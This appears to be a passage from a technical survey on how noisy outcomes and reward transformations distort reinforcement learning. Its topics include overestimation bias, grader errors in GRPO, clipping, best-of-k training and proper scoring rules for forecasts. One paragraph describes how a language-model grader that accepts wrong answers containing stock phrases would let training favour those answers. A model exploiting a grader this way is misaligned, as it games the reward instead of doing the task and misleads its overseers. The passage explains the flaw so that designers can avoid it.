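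The bias matters especially in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Every update adds the immediate reward to the highest estimated value in the next state, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states that lead there. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, explain when this leads to a worse policy. If the gap between the values of two actions is much larger than the noise, the better action still looks better. If the gap is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses little reward. The bias therefore does the most damage when the gap is between these extremes, although overestimates that spread from other states can also hide a large gap.

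An agent that keeps acting on its estimates will partly correct them. It tries an overestimated action more often, and the extra tries bring that action's average reward down. For example, if a gamble pays 50 or nothing and the agent first wins on its tenth try, the average is 5, and 41 straight losses then bring it below 1. An agent that learns only from old records cannot correct its estimates this way because it cannot try the action again.

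Fox and colleagues reduce the bias by delaying the choice of a best action. Their method, G-learning, starts by averaging the estimates over all actions and gradually puts more weight on the highest. In the example with ten gambles, a plain average gives about 0.55, the maximum gives 3.75, and the true value of the best action is 1. Some intermediate weighting would therefore be right on average, but nobody knows it in advance, so Fox and colleagues increase the weight steadily at a rate chosen from short trial runs. An older method, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value.

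### Imitating the winners

Other methods copy past successes instead of estimating values. Decision Transformer is trained on recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. The designer then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail when returns depend on luck, however much data the model has.

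Suppose the records contain equal numbers of safe actions and gambles. Only winning gambles returned more than 1, so an agent that imitates only episodes with returns above 1 always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. If the designer instead selects episodes that returned at least 1, about 99% of them are safe actions, and the agent nearly always plays safe. The size of the dataset changes neither result.

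Selecting episodes by their return distorts the odds. Among episodes that returned 50, the gamble won every time, which no policy could achieve in the real world. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way reliably achieves a target only if, for any history of states and actions, the probabilities of the next state are the same in the selected episodes as in all episodes.

Their method, ESPER, groups episodes by how the agent behaved, so that each group includes both good and bad luck. One neural network assigns the groups, and another tries to predict the next state from the history and the group. Training pushes the first network to make the group label useless for that prediction but useful for predicting the agent's actions. ESPER then calculates each group's average return and trains the policy to aim for a given average. In the example, it would ideally put the safe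 actions in one group with an average of 1 and the gambles in another with an average of 0.5. Asking for an average of 1 would then lead the policy to choose the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. If the recorded actions were chosen at random, a third of the episodes that returned 1 come from the bad action, so an agent that copies those episodes averages −0.17. The other tasks were a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes leaves a column open. The highest possible average is 1 in every task. CQL is a method that estimates values cautiously from recorded data.

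| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's text reports that the method achieved no more than 0.2. In 2048, training Decision Transformer on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help, which is what the theory predicts. The tasks are small, with three training runs each. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment to separate behaviour from luck. Earlier tests did not reveal the problem because most standard tasks involve little or no chance.

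### Giving up after bad luck

Luck can also make an agent abandon a good option. If the gamble's prize were 200 instead of 50, it would pay 2 on average, making it better than the safe action. But there would still be a 90% chance that it hadn't paid after ten tries. If it hadn't, an agent that always chose the action with the higher average so far would play safe from then on and never discover its mistake.

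Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. An agent keeps trying actions it overestimates, which corrects the estimates, but it avoids actions it underestimates and so doesn't collect the evidence that would correct them. The errors that remain therefore tend to be underestimates, mostly of risky actions, because their early results vary most. The agent can look risk-averse even though its reward contains no penalty for risk.

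The remedy is to keep trying every action. Q-learning is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy only if the agent never stops returning to each action in each state. This can take many decisions. With the prize at 200, the agent needs about 1,600 gambles before the gap between the two actions is twice its standard error. If it gambles on 5% of its decisions, that takes about 32,000 decisions.

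### Giving rare successes extra weight

Many training samples confirm what an agent already does. Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, proposes saving computation by learning only from the most informative ones. His score for a sample, called delight, is

$$\text{delight}=\text{advantage}\times\big(-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big).$$

It is high when an action the policy rarely takes does better than expected. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, an agent that learned from only the top 3% of samples improved faster than one trained with plain policy gradients.

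Osband illustrates where the method fails with the same safe action and gamble as above. Suppose the policy gambles 1% of the time. A win then has a delight of about 226 and a loss about −4.6, while the safe action scores just above zero. A rule that keeps only positive scores learns from every win and ignores every loss. Let $p$ be the probability of gambling, and let the baseline be the policy's average reward. The expected change in the log-odds of gambling is

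$$-0.5\,p(1-p)\ \text{ with all samples,}\qquad (0.49-0.495\,p)\,p(1-p)\ \text{ with positive scores only.}$$

The second expression stays positive until $p$ reaches 99%. When the losses are discarded, an agent that would have learned to avoid the gamble learns to take it almost always.

Osband calls this the gambling pathology. His proposition covers a worse action whose rewards follow a normal distribution. The action's reward almost never exceeds the baseline when the noise is small compared with the gap between the actions, but it does so in a substantial share of tries when the noise is much larger. The less often the policy takes the action, the more weight each of these lucky results gets.

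Osband tested this on MNIST by adding zero-mean noise to the reward whenever the agent answered "0". The method that weights samples by delight did better than plain policy gradients when the noise had a standard deviation below 1, but it collapsed near 1, while the plain method declined gradually. When every answer got equally noisy rewards, the two methods declined together, so the harm came from noise that was larger for one action than for the others. Osband notes that no score based on a single reward and the policy's probabilities can distinguish a real breakthrough from a lucky draw. To tell them apart, the agent needs more tries of the same action or separate knowledge of how noisy its reward is.

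### Replaying one history

Noisy outcomes average out only if the random events behind them vary between episodes. As Rawat notes, researchers with a simulator can easily generate millions of episodes, whereas an agent that learns from a fixed log has only the data in it. A trading agent usually has one price history and goes through it many times. Its choices can vary from pass to pass, but the market's moves stay the same.

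Suppose a 1,000-day history shows what the gamble would have paid each day, and it would have paid on 10 of them. A policy that can recognise individual days, from the date or an unusual combination of prices, can gamble on those 10 days and play safe on the rest. It earns 1,490 on this history, or 1.49 a day, although no policy can average more than 1 a day in the long run. If it gambles on 1% of new days because they resemble the old winners, it earns 0.995 a day on average, and if it gambles on half of them, it earns 0.75.

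The noise on a given day is the same in every pass, so it acts as a bias that depends on the day and the action, and further training makes the agent fit it more closely. In the variance formula, $K$ counts independent episodes, so a thousand passes over one history do not count as a thousand episodes. A designer can make memorising harder by removing inputs that identify particular days and by stopping training early. Testing on later days reveals memorisation, but if the designer uses those days to choose among many policies, the winner's curse applies again.

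### Graders that err at random

When a program or another model marks a language model's answers, the reward is usually 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", and the grader sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects 20% of correct ones (false negatives). The average error depends on the answer, so this is bias in the earlier sense. But correct answers still earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. In general,

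$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recorded reward}]=\text{FPR}+J\cdot\Pr(\text{correct}),\qquad J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR},$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. As long as $J$ is above zero, the grader is better than chance and a more accurate policy earns a higher expected reward.

Two papers appear to disagree about how random mistakes affect training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they slow training without changing its final result, provided that $J$ is positive. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of mistakes leads to strictly lower final accuracy.

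Rad and colleagues model GRPO with very small updates. Let $q$ be the probability of a correct answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. In the simplest version of their model,

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

Everything except $J$ is positive, so accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is positive, falls towards zero if $J$ is negative, and stays the same on average if $J=0$. For accuracy to rise, the model also has to answer correctly some of the time at the start, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

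They checked this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the grader's verdicts at random. Accuracy began at about 12.8%. After 1,410 updates it was 20.8% with a perfect grader, 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$. The type of mistake also mattered. At $J=0.3$, accuracy was 16.0% with a grader that rejected 70% of correct answers and 14.6% with one that accepted 70% of wrong answers.

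El Mansouri and colleagues keep GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $q_0$ is the starting model's accuracy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, their result implies that training settles where

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}+\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma}.$$

Grader mistakes weaken the effect of the reward but leave the penalty for moving away from the starting model unchanged, so training settles closer to that model. The formula gives these results for a model that starts with 20% accuracy.

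| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Final accuracy, perfect grader | Final accuracy, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 50% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The penalty accounts for the disagreement. Rad and colleagues set it to zero in their main analysis and their experiments. When they add it, they also find that training stops short of full accuracy, and that the shortfall disappears as the penalty weight approaches zero. Random mistakes therefore lower the final accuracy when there is a fixed penalty, but only delay reaching full accuracy when there is none, provided training continues long enough.

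The experiments alone cannot show whether grading errors slow learning or lower the accuracy a model eventually reaches. El Mansouri and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems and got 74.3% accuracy with a perfect grader, 69.4% with the error rates in the table above, and 48.4% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives. Either effect could produce these gaps. Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 updates are too few to show where accuracy would settle.

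El Mansouri and colleagues propose estimating the two error rates on examples with known answers and replacing each recorded reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}.$$

On average, correct answers then earn 1 and wrong ones 0. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, so the correction only multiplies the reward by $1/J$. Multiplying the penalty weight by $J$ instead would give the same balance between reward and penalty. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also adjust the divisor. In their largest gain with a real grader, the correction raised accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. That grader rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones.

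Both analyses assume that, on a given question, the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Real graders can accept some wrong answers more often than others. El Mansouri and colleagues mention language-model graders that accept wrong solutions because they contain phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step." Suppose a grader accepts 80% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and 90% of wrong ones with such a phrase. If the phrase is rare at first, $J$ is close to 0.7 and the grader looks safe. But wrong answers with the phrase get the highest average reward, so training without a penalty will favour them once the model begins to produce them. An error in the answer key has a similar effect on a single question, because the grader rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one every time.

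## What clipping, thresholds and other transformations do to noisy outcomes

Designers often transform outcomes before an agent learns from them, usually to keep training stable. They may cut off extreme values, take square roots, or replace a profit figure with "won" or "lost". If the outcomes are noisy, these changes can alter which decision earns the highest average reward.

The underlying fact is Jensen's inequality. If a function $g$ is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards like a square root, then

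$$\mathbb{E}[g(Y)]\le g(\mathbb{E}[Y]).$$

For a convex function, which bends upwards like a square, the inequality is reversed. When the noise is small, the size of the effect is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[g(Y)]\approx g(\mu)+\tfrac12\,g''(\mu)\operatorname{Var}(Y),$$

where $\mu$ is the average outcome. The second derivative $g''$ is negative for a concave function and positive for a convex one. A concave reward therefore lowers the score of an uncertain option, and a convex reward raises it.

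Suppose an agent has three options. It can abstain and get 0. It can take a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 30 otherwise, which averages −0.55. Or it can buy a lottery ticket that loses 1 with probability 0.99 and wins 60 otherwise, which averages −0.39. Abstaining is best, but few of the rewards below rank it first.

| Reward | Abstain | Frequent small win | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
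| Actual amount | 0 | −0.55 | −0.39 |
| Clipped to the range −1 to 1 | 0 | +0.90 | −0.98 |
| 1 for a profit, otherwise 0 | 0 | +0.95 | +0.01 |
| Square root, sign kept | 0 | +0.68 | −0.91 |
| Square, sign kept | 0 | −44.05 | +35.01 |
| Logarithm of the average exponential | 0 | +0.95 | +55.39 |
| Best of ten tries | 0 | +1.00 | +4.83 |

The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Every transformation in the table ranks at least one losing bet above abstaining. Clipping at any symmetric limit below 19 shrinks the loss of 30 enough to make the frequent small win look profitable.

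### Which changes are safe

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies by expected return, whether a task has one step or many. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking when all episodes have the same length. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) points out that this is also true in an endless task with a discount factor $\gamma<1$. There, replacing each reward $r$ with $kr+b$, where $k>0$, changes a policy's expected return from $J$ to $kJ+b/(1-\gamma)$, and the added term is the same for every policy.

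Adding a constant to the reward at every step can do harm when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. Suppose the agent can stop after one step for a reward of 2, or work for ten steps and then receive 5. Without discounting, working is better. If the designer subtracts 1 at every step, the totals become 1 and −5, and the agent stops after one step.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an even larger class of changes that do, but in general, constructing such a change requires knowing which actions are best.

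A change to the rewards that preserves the best policy can still make that policy harder to find. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a standard policy-gradient method on a simple game called Catch scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards, but only 0.002 with rewards multiplied by 1,000 and 0.008 with rewards divided by 1,000. Adding a constant can change how an agent explores. If its estimates start near zero, a positive constant makes the actions it has tried look better than the others, so it tends to repeat them.

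Applying an increasing function to rewards preserves the order of two outcomes that are certain in a single decision. Over several steps the order can change, because the agent adds up the transformed rewards. For example, one reward of 3 is worth more than two rewards of 1, but after taking square roots the totals are 1.73 and 2.

A designer who wants to use a curve should therefore be ready to defend it as a utility function, which specifies how much each outcome is worth. Clipping at −1 means that losing 30 is no worse than losing 1, and squaring means that the lottery ticket is as good as a certain gain of 5.92. Few people would defend either when the outcomes are amounts of money. Some curves are defensible, such as the logarithm of wealth for an investor or a penalty chosen to discourage risk.

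### Clipping in Atari agents

Clipping became common through DQN, an agent that learned to play many Atari video games in 2015. Scores differ greatly between games, and DQN's designers wanted the same settings for all of them, so they limited every reward to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that this makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but with clipping the agent values it no more than a pellet. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, describe a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping gives the agent no reason to knock down more than one pin.

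Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which keeps a running average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns the network is trying to predict. The network learns to predict $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the return $Y$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the weights $w$ and offset $b$ of the network's last layer:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

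This adjustment keeps every prediction the same in the original units. Because one scale applies to all actions, a large reward remains larger than a small one. In the Catch experiment, Pop-Art raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were a thousand times their usual size, but it did not help when they were a thousandth of their usual size.

The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 Atari games. It learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, but it did worse in some other games, such as Time Pilot, where it learned to shoot the mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which brought many points at once. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' short horizon, since both considered only the next dozen or so seconds.

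Later results also show that clipping can help despite changing the objective. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on all 57 Atari games with Pop-Art reached a median score of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, the median was about 60% with clipping and close to zero without it. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many Atari games happen to be designed so that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, works well. This doesn't hold for a trading agent, because one large loss can outweigh many small profits.

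Clipping can also come back through the learning rule. DQN limited its prediction errors as well as its rewards, and Pohlen and colleagues use the Huber loss, which has the same effect for errors larger than 1. Each outcome pulls the estimated value towards itself, but a loss of 30 then pulls no harder than a loss of 1. For the frequent small win, the estimate $q$ settles where the pulls balance,

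$$0.95\,(1-q)=0.05,$$

which gives about +0.95 instead of −0.55. The reward code would pass any inspection, and the agent would still take the bet. Dividing all rewards by 61 first avoids the problem for both bets, because no error is then larger than 1.

### Square roots and logarithms of values

Pohlen and colleagues also wanted to keep large and small rewards distinct. They left the rewards alone and compressed the agent's value estimates with the function

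$$h(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\big)+0.01z.$$

At each update, the method converts the compressed value of the next state back to ordinary units, adds the reward, and compresses the sum again. The network learns to predict

$$h\big(r+\gamma\,h^{-1}(Q_{\text{next}})\big).$$

They prove that this preserves the best policy if $h$ is a straight line through zero with a positive slope, or if the environment is deterministic. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method became the dominant one for Atari agents that use unclipped rewards. One of the best-known of these agents, described in *Agent57* (2020), uses the same kind of function.

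When outcomes are random, the network averages compressed values, so Jensen's inequality applies again. The bet with frequent small wins has an average compressed value of 0.16, which converts back to about +0.34. This losing bet appears profitable because the function compresses the loss of 30 more than the gain of 1. Success on Atari is weak evidence that the method avoids this problem, because the games involve little chance.

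*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) gives a remedy for the same problem with a logarithm. The method first moves the old estimate a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the new outcome in ordinary units, then takes the logarithm and updates the network. Most of the averaging over luck therefore happens before the transformation. Applying this remedy to Pohlen and colleagues' function gives these values for the frequent small win, whose true value is −0.55.

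| Fraction $\beta$ | Learned value |
|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | +0.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | −0.48 |

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that their method reaches the correct values if $\beta$ shrinks to zero and the step sizes meet the usual conditions. In their test on a random chain of 50 states, the error never came close to zero without the correction. In practice they used $\beta=0.1$, which would be too large for a bet with such a rare and heavy loss.

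### Win-or-lose thresholds

A threshold gives the agent the same reward however far it exceeds some level. This is the right reward when all that matters is whether the agent exceeds the level. Rawat describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, learned from an outcome of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A player with this reward should prefer a 90% chance of winning by one point to an 80% chance of winning by fifty, which is also the better choice under the rules of a match.

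In trading, the same reward makes the risks an agent takes depend on its current profit or loss. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 if it ends the year with any profit, and it has one decision left. If it is 5 behind, only the lottery can bring it into profit, so it buys the ticket. If it is 20 ahead, it avoids the frequent small win, because losing 30 would leave it with a loss for the year. But it has no reason to refuse the lottery ticket, which loses money on average but cannot wipe out its profit. A designer should therefore test a threshold with the agent behind, at break-even and ahead.

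### Exponentiated returns

Some methods treat choosing an action as a problem of probability. They assume that a course of action is more likely to count as "optimal" the higher its reward, with the probability growing exponentially, and then ask which action the agent probably took, given that everything went optimally. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on this approach, shows that the value of an action then becomes

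$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big].$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Because the exponential is convex, one very good possibility can dominate the average. The lottery ticket gets a value of 55.39, close to its top prize. Assuming that everything went well distorts the odds, as imitating only successful episodes does, so the method calculates values as if the agent could partly control its luck.

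Designers can weaken the effect by dividing rewards by a number called the temperature before taking exponentials. But the lottery scores below abstaining only when the temperature exceeds about 65, and a temperature that high makes most ordinary rewards hard to tell apart. The tutorial describes a better remedy, in which the environment's probabilities stay fixed and the method adjusts only the agent's actions. The value then becomes $r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, which takes an ordinary average over possible next states. The corrected method still rewards the agent for varying its actions, but it no longer favours a gamble for its best possible result.

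### The best of several tries

A language model can often write several answers to one question, and a user may need only one of them to be right. Best-of-$k$ training rewards the model for the best of $k$ answers instead of the average. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) shows how to divide the credit by giving each answer the amount by which it is expected to beat the best of $k-1$ others. An answer that beats none of them gets no credit.

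If all ten answers are lottery tickets, a winning ticket gets a credit of about 56 and a losing one gets 0, so losing carries no penalty. Many learning methods subtract a baseline from these credits, but that does not restore the penalty.

This objective is sensible when someone can easily pick out the best answer, as with programs that have to pass a set of tests. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) measures the downside of this objective. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once to optimise single answers and once to optimise the best of eight.

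| Training objective | Correct with one try | At least one correct in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Best of eight | 20.7% | 48.4% |

Training for the best of eight answers raised the chance of at least one success in 16 tries by almost 6 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of a single answer by about 1.5 points. Which model is better depends on how people will use it.

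The same paper gives an example where the agent picks a number with random error. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero above 1. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent with one try should aim for about 0.86, to leave a margin. With more tries, the best aim moves closer to 1, because a single safe result is enough. Best-of-$k$ training therefore shrinks safety margins, which is dangerous when every attempt has real consequences. For example, a trader who buys ten lottery tickets pays for all ten and loses 3.90 on average, even though the best ticket averages +4.83.

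### Ranks and prizes

Ranking outcomes within a group removes differences of scale, so it is a tempting way to handle extreme values. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each rival whose result it beats. The frequent small win beats abstaining 95% of the time and the lottery 94% of the time, while abstaining beats the lottery 99% of the time. Ranking puts the frequent small win first, although it has the worst average of the three, because it counts a loss of 30 as one defeat. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps the relative sizes of rewards within a group, but the scale changes from one group to the next.)

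Giving the whole reward to the winner also encourages contestants to take risks. Suppose ten agents compete for one prize and split it if they tie. If all of them take the frequent small win, each earns a tenth of the prize on average. If one agent switches to a bet that gains 2 with probability 0.3 and loses 30 otherwise, its average result falls to −20.4, but it wins the prize at least 30% of the time. Training many trading agents and keeping only the most profitable has the same effect.

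### Logarithmic rewards from an uncertain classifier

As with unreliable graders, the noise can come from whatever computes the reward. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose reward comes from a classifier that is still learning. In one task, the agent moves a small window across a cluttered image, and the classifier guesses which digit the image contains. The reward depends on $q$, the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit. Researchers often use $\log q$ minus a constant, but Li and colleagues propose $q$ minus a constant.

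Let $p$ be the probability an ideal classifier would give, and let $\delta=q-p$ be the error. If the error averages zero, the linear reward has no bias, but the logarithmic one has a bias of about

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{2p^2}.$$

Suppose the estimate of $p$ is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. The logarithm then lowers the average reward by about 0.005 when $p$ is 0.5, but by 0.14 when $p$ is 0.1. The reduction is largest when the agent has gathered little information, which discourages it from exploring early in training.

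Li and colleagues compared the two rewards, with negative values set to zero, against a third that gives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The linear reward gave the best results on all three of their tasks, with three training runs per experiment. Its lead was largest in a task where the agent receives one of 128 labels and must walk to a place that reveals which label it received. The researchers calculated the score for that task from the average logarithmic reward, so agents trained on the linear reward did better even by the logarithmic measure.

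A further experiment on the digit task supports their explanation. When the rewards came from a classifier that had already finished training, all three did about equally well, so the differences must have come mostly from noise. Removing the curve helped, but so did setting negative rewards to zero, which added about 23 learned labels in the walking task. Li and colleagues justify this cut-off by arguing that an ideal classifier should rarely do worse than chance. But when $p$ is close to chance, the cut-off discards downward errors and keeps upward ones, which creates a positive bias that may itself have encouraged exploration.

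### Checking the order by simulation

A designer can find most of these faults before training by running options of known value through the complete reward code. The three options in the first table are a good start because one has a rare large loss and another a rare large gain. For a real application, the amounts and probabilities should resemble the most extreme outcomes the agent could encounter.

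It also helps to include two options that should tie. *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (2023) proves that giving a reward of $R/p$ with probability $p$, instead of $R$ every time, leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. A guaranteed reward of 1 should therefore score the same as a 10% chance of 10. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 lowers the second option's expected score to 0.1, while taking the best of ten tries raises it to about 6.5. The direction of the error shows whether the code penalises or favours rare gains.

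The test has four steps.

1. Draw about a million outcomes for each option. With the three options above, the gap between the two bets is only 0.16, and a few thousand draws would often put them in the wrong order by chance.
2. Pass the outcomes through the same code as in training, including cost deductions, clipping, running averages and any comparison within a group. If a step depends on the agent's position or on its rivals, repeat the test with different positions and rivals.
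3. Average the resulting rewards and compare their order with the order of the true values. If they differ, switch off one step at a time until the correct order returns.
4. Train a small agent to choose among the options, using the real learning rule and loss function, and check which one it settles on. This step can reveal faults such as clipped prediction errors, which the average rewards do not show.

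If the designer chose a curve deliberately, the correct order in step 3 is the order of expected utility, which has to be worked out by hand before the test.

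## Rewarding probability forecasts

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the yes-or-no outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability. The outcome can still be used to reward the forecaster through proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give the highest average score when the forecaster reports the probability it actually believes. These rules work only if the learning method preserves the size of each score, and the standard form of GRPO does not.

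### Why the honest report earns the most

The most common of these rules is the Brier score. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the reported probability. The reward is $-(p-Y)^2$. If the event's probability is $q$, given what the forecaster knows, the expected reward is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=-(p-q)^2-q(1-q).$$

The last term is the average penalty due to chance, and the report doesn't affect it. The other term is zero when $p=q$ and negative otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes the expected reward, and a misreport lowers it by the square of the error. Calculating the reward doesn't require knowing $q$.

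Other rewards that look reasonable lack this property. The table gives the average reward for an event with a true probability of 70%.

| Report | Negative Brier score | 1 for being on the right side of 50% | Probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | −0.246 | 0.70 | 0.504 |
| 70% | −0.210 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 90% | −0.250 | 0.70 | 0.660 |
| 99% | −0.294 | 0.70 | 0.696 |

Paying for the right side of 50% gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 70% to 51% or 99%. Paying it the probability it gave to the actual outcome is worse, because that reward is highest for a claim of certainty. (The linear reward that worked well for Li and colleagues went to an agent that did not choose the probability itself.)

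The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that it penalizes extreme errors more strongly than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier loss is about four times the loss from a forecast of 50%, while the logarithmic loss is almost seven times as large. After a forecast of 0%, the logarithmic loss is infinite, so programmers usually cap it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that the cap makes the rule slightly improper. For example, if the score treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance can expect a better score by reporting zero.

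*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness. A sharp forecaster gives probabilities far from 50% when the evidence allows it. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier loss of 0.25. One who can tell the events with a 90% chance from those with a 10% chance, and gives those probabilities, is also perfectly calibrated but has an average loss of only 0.09.

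The scores are still noisy. For events with a 70% chance, reporting 70% beats reporting 60% by only 0.01 per question on average, and it takes about 340 questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

When GRPO trains a forecaster, all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose half the answers are 70%, the other half are 80%, and the true probability is 70%. The advantage of an 80% answer is then as follows.

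| Outcome | Chance | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | +0.025 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.005 | +0.4 |

When training subtracts only the mean, the model learns to report 70%, because the penalty for overconfidence is rarer than the gain but three times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty and the gain the same size, so the reward depends only on which report was closer to the outcome. For any event that is more likely than not, the higher report then scores better on average.

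Ye and colleagues give a general formula for this distortion. Let $q_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the answers' scores if $k$ happens, and $\epsilon$ the small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. In a large group, the update pushes reports towards

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

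instead of $q_k$. The two agree only if the scores vary equally under every outcome. Subtracting the mean of $G$ answers only multiplies the average update by $1-1/G$.

The following worked example is an original derivation from this formula, not a result from the paper. Suppose that the answers bunch closely around a probability $m$, with a small spread $s$, and that $\epsilon$ is negligible. The standard deviation of the Brier scores is then about $2(1-m)s$ if the event happens and $2ms$ if it doesn't, which gives a target of

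$$\tilde q=\frac{qm}{qm+(1-q)(1-m)}.$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and the model's reports are near 0.7, the target is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. Once the reports have moved there, the target is 0.93, and after that 0.97. The target odds are always the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. For any event with a probability above 50%, the target is therefore always above the current reports, so they drift upwards until they approach 100% or become so similar to one another that $\epsilon$ matters. For events below 50%, the reports drift towards zero. The logarithmic score leads to exactly the same target, so switching to it does not stop the drift.

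The formula holds for a fixed set of evidence and describes only the next update. Ye and colleagues also stress that with three or more outcomes, the distortion can flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, rather than cause overconfidence. It always sharpens the forecast if the scores vary less under more likely outcomes.

### Overconfidence about genes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found the problem for yes-or-no outcomes. In their first experiment, they simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category a random true probability. A minimal model learned to pick one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category. In the second, a language model with 4 billion parameters estimated the probability that turning down a certain gene in a real laboratory test would strongly change a given pattern of activity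 in other genes. The researchers tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

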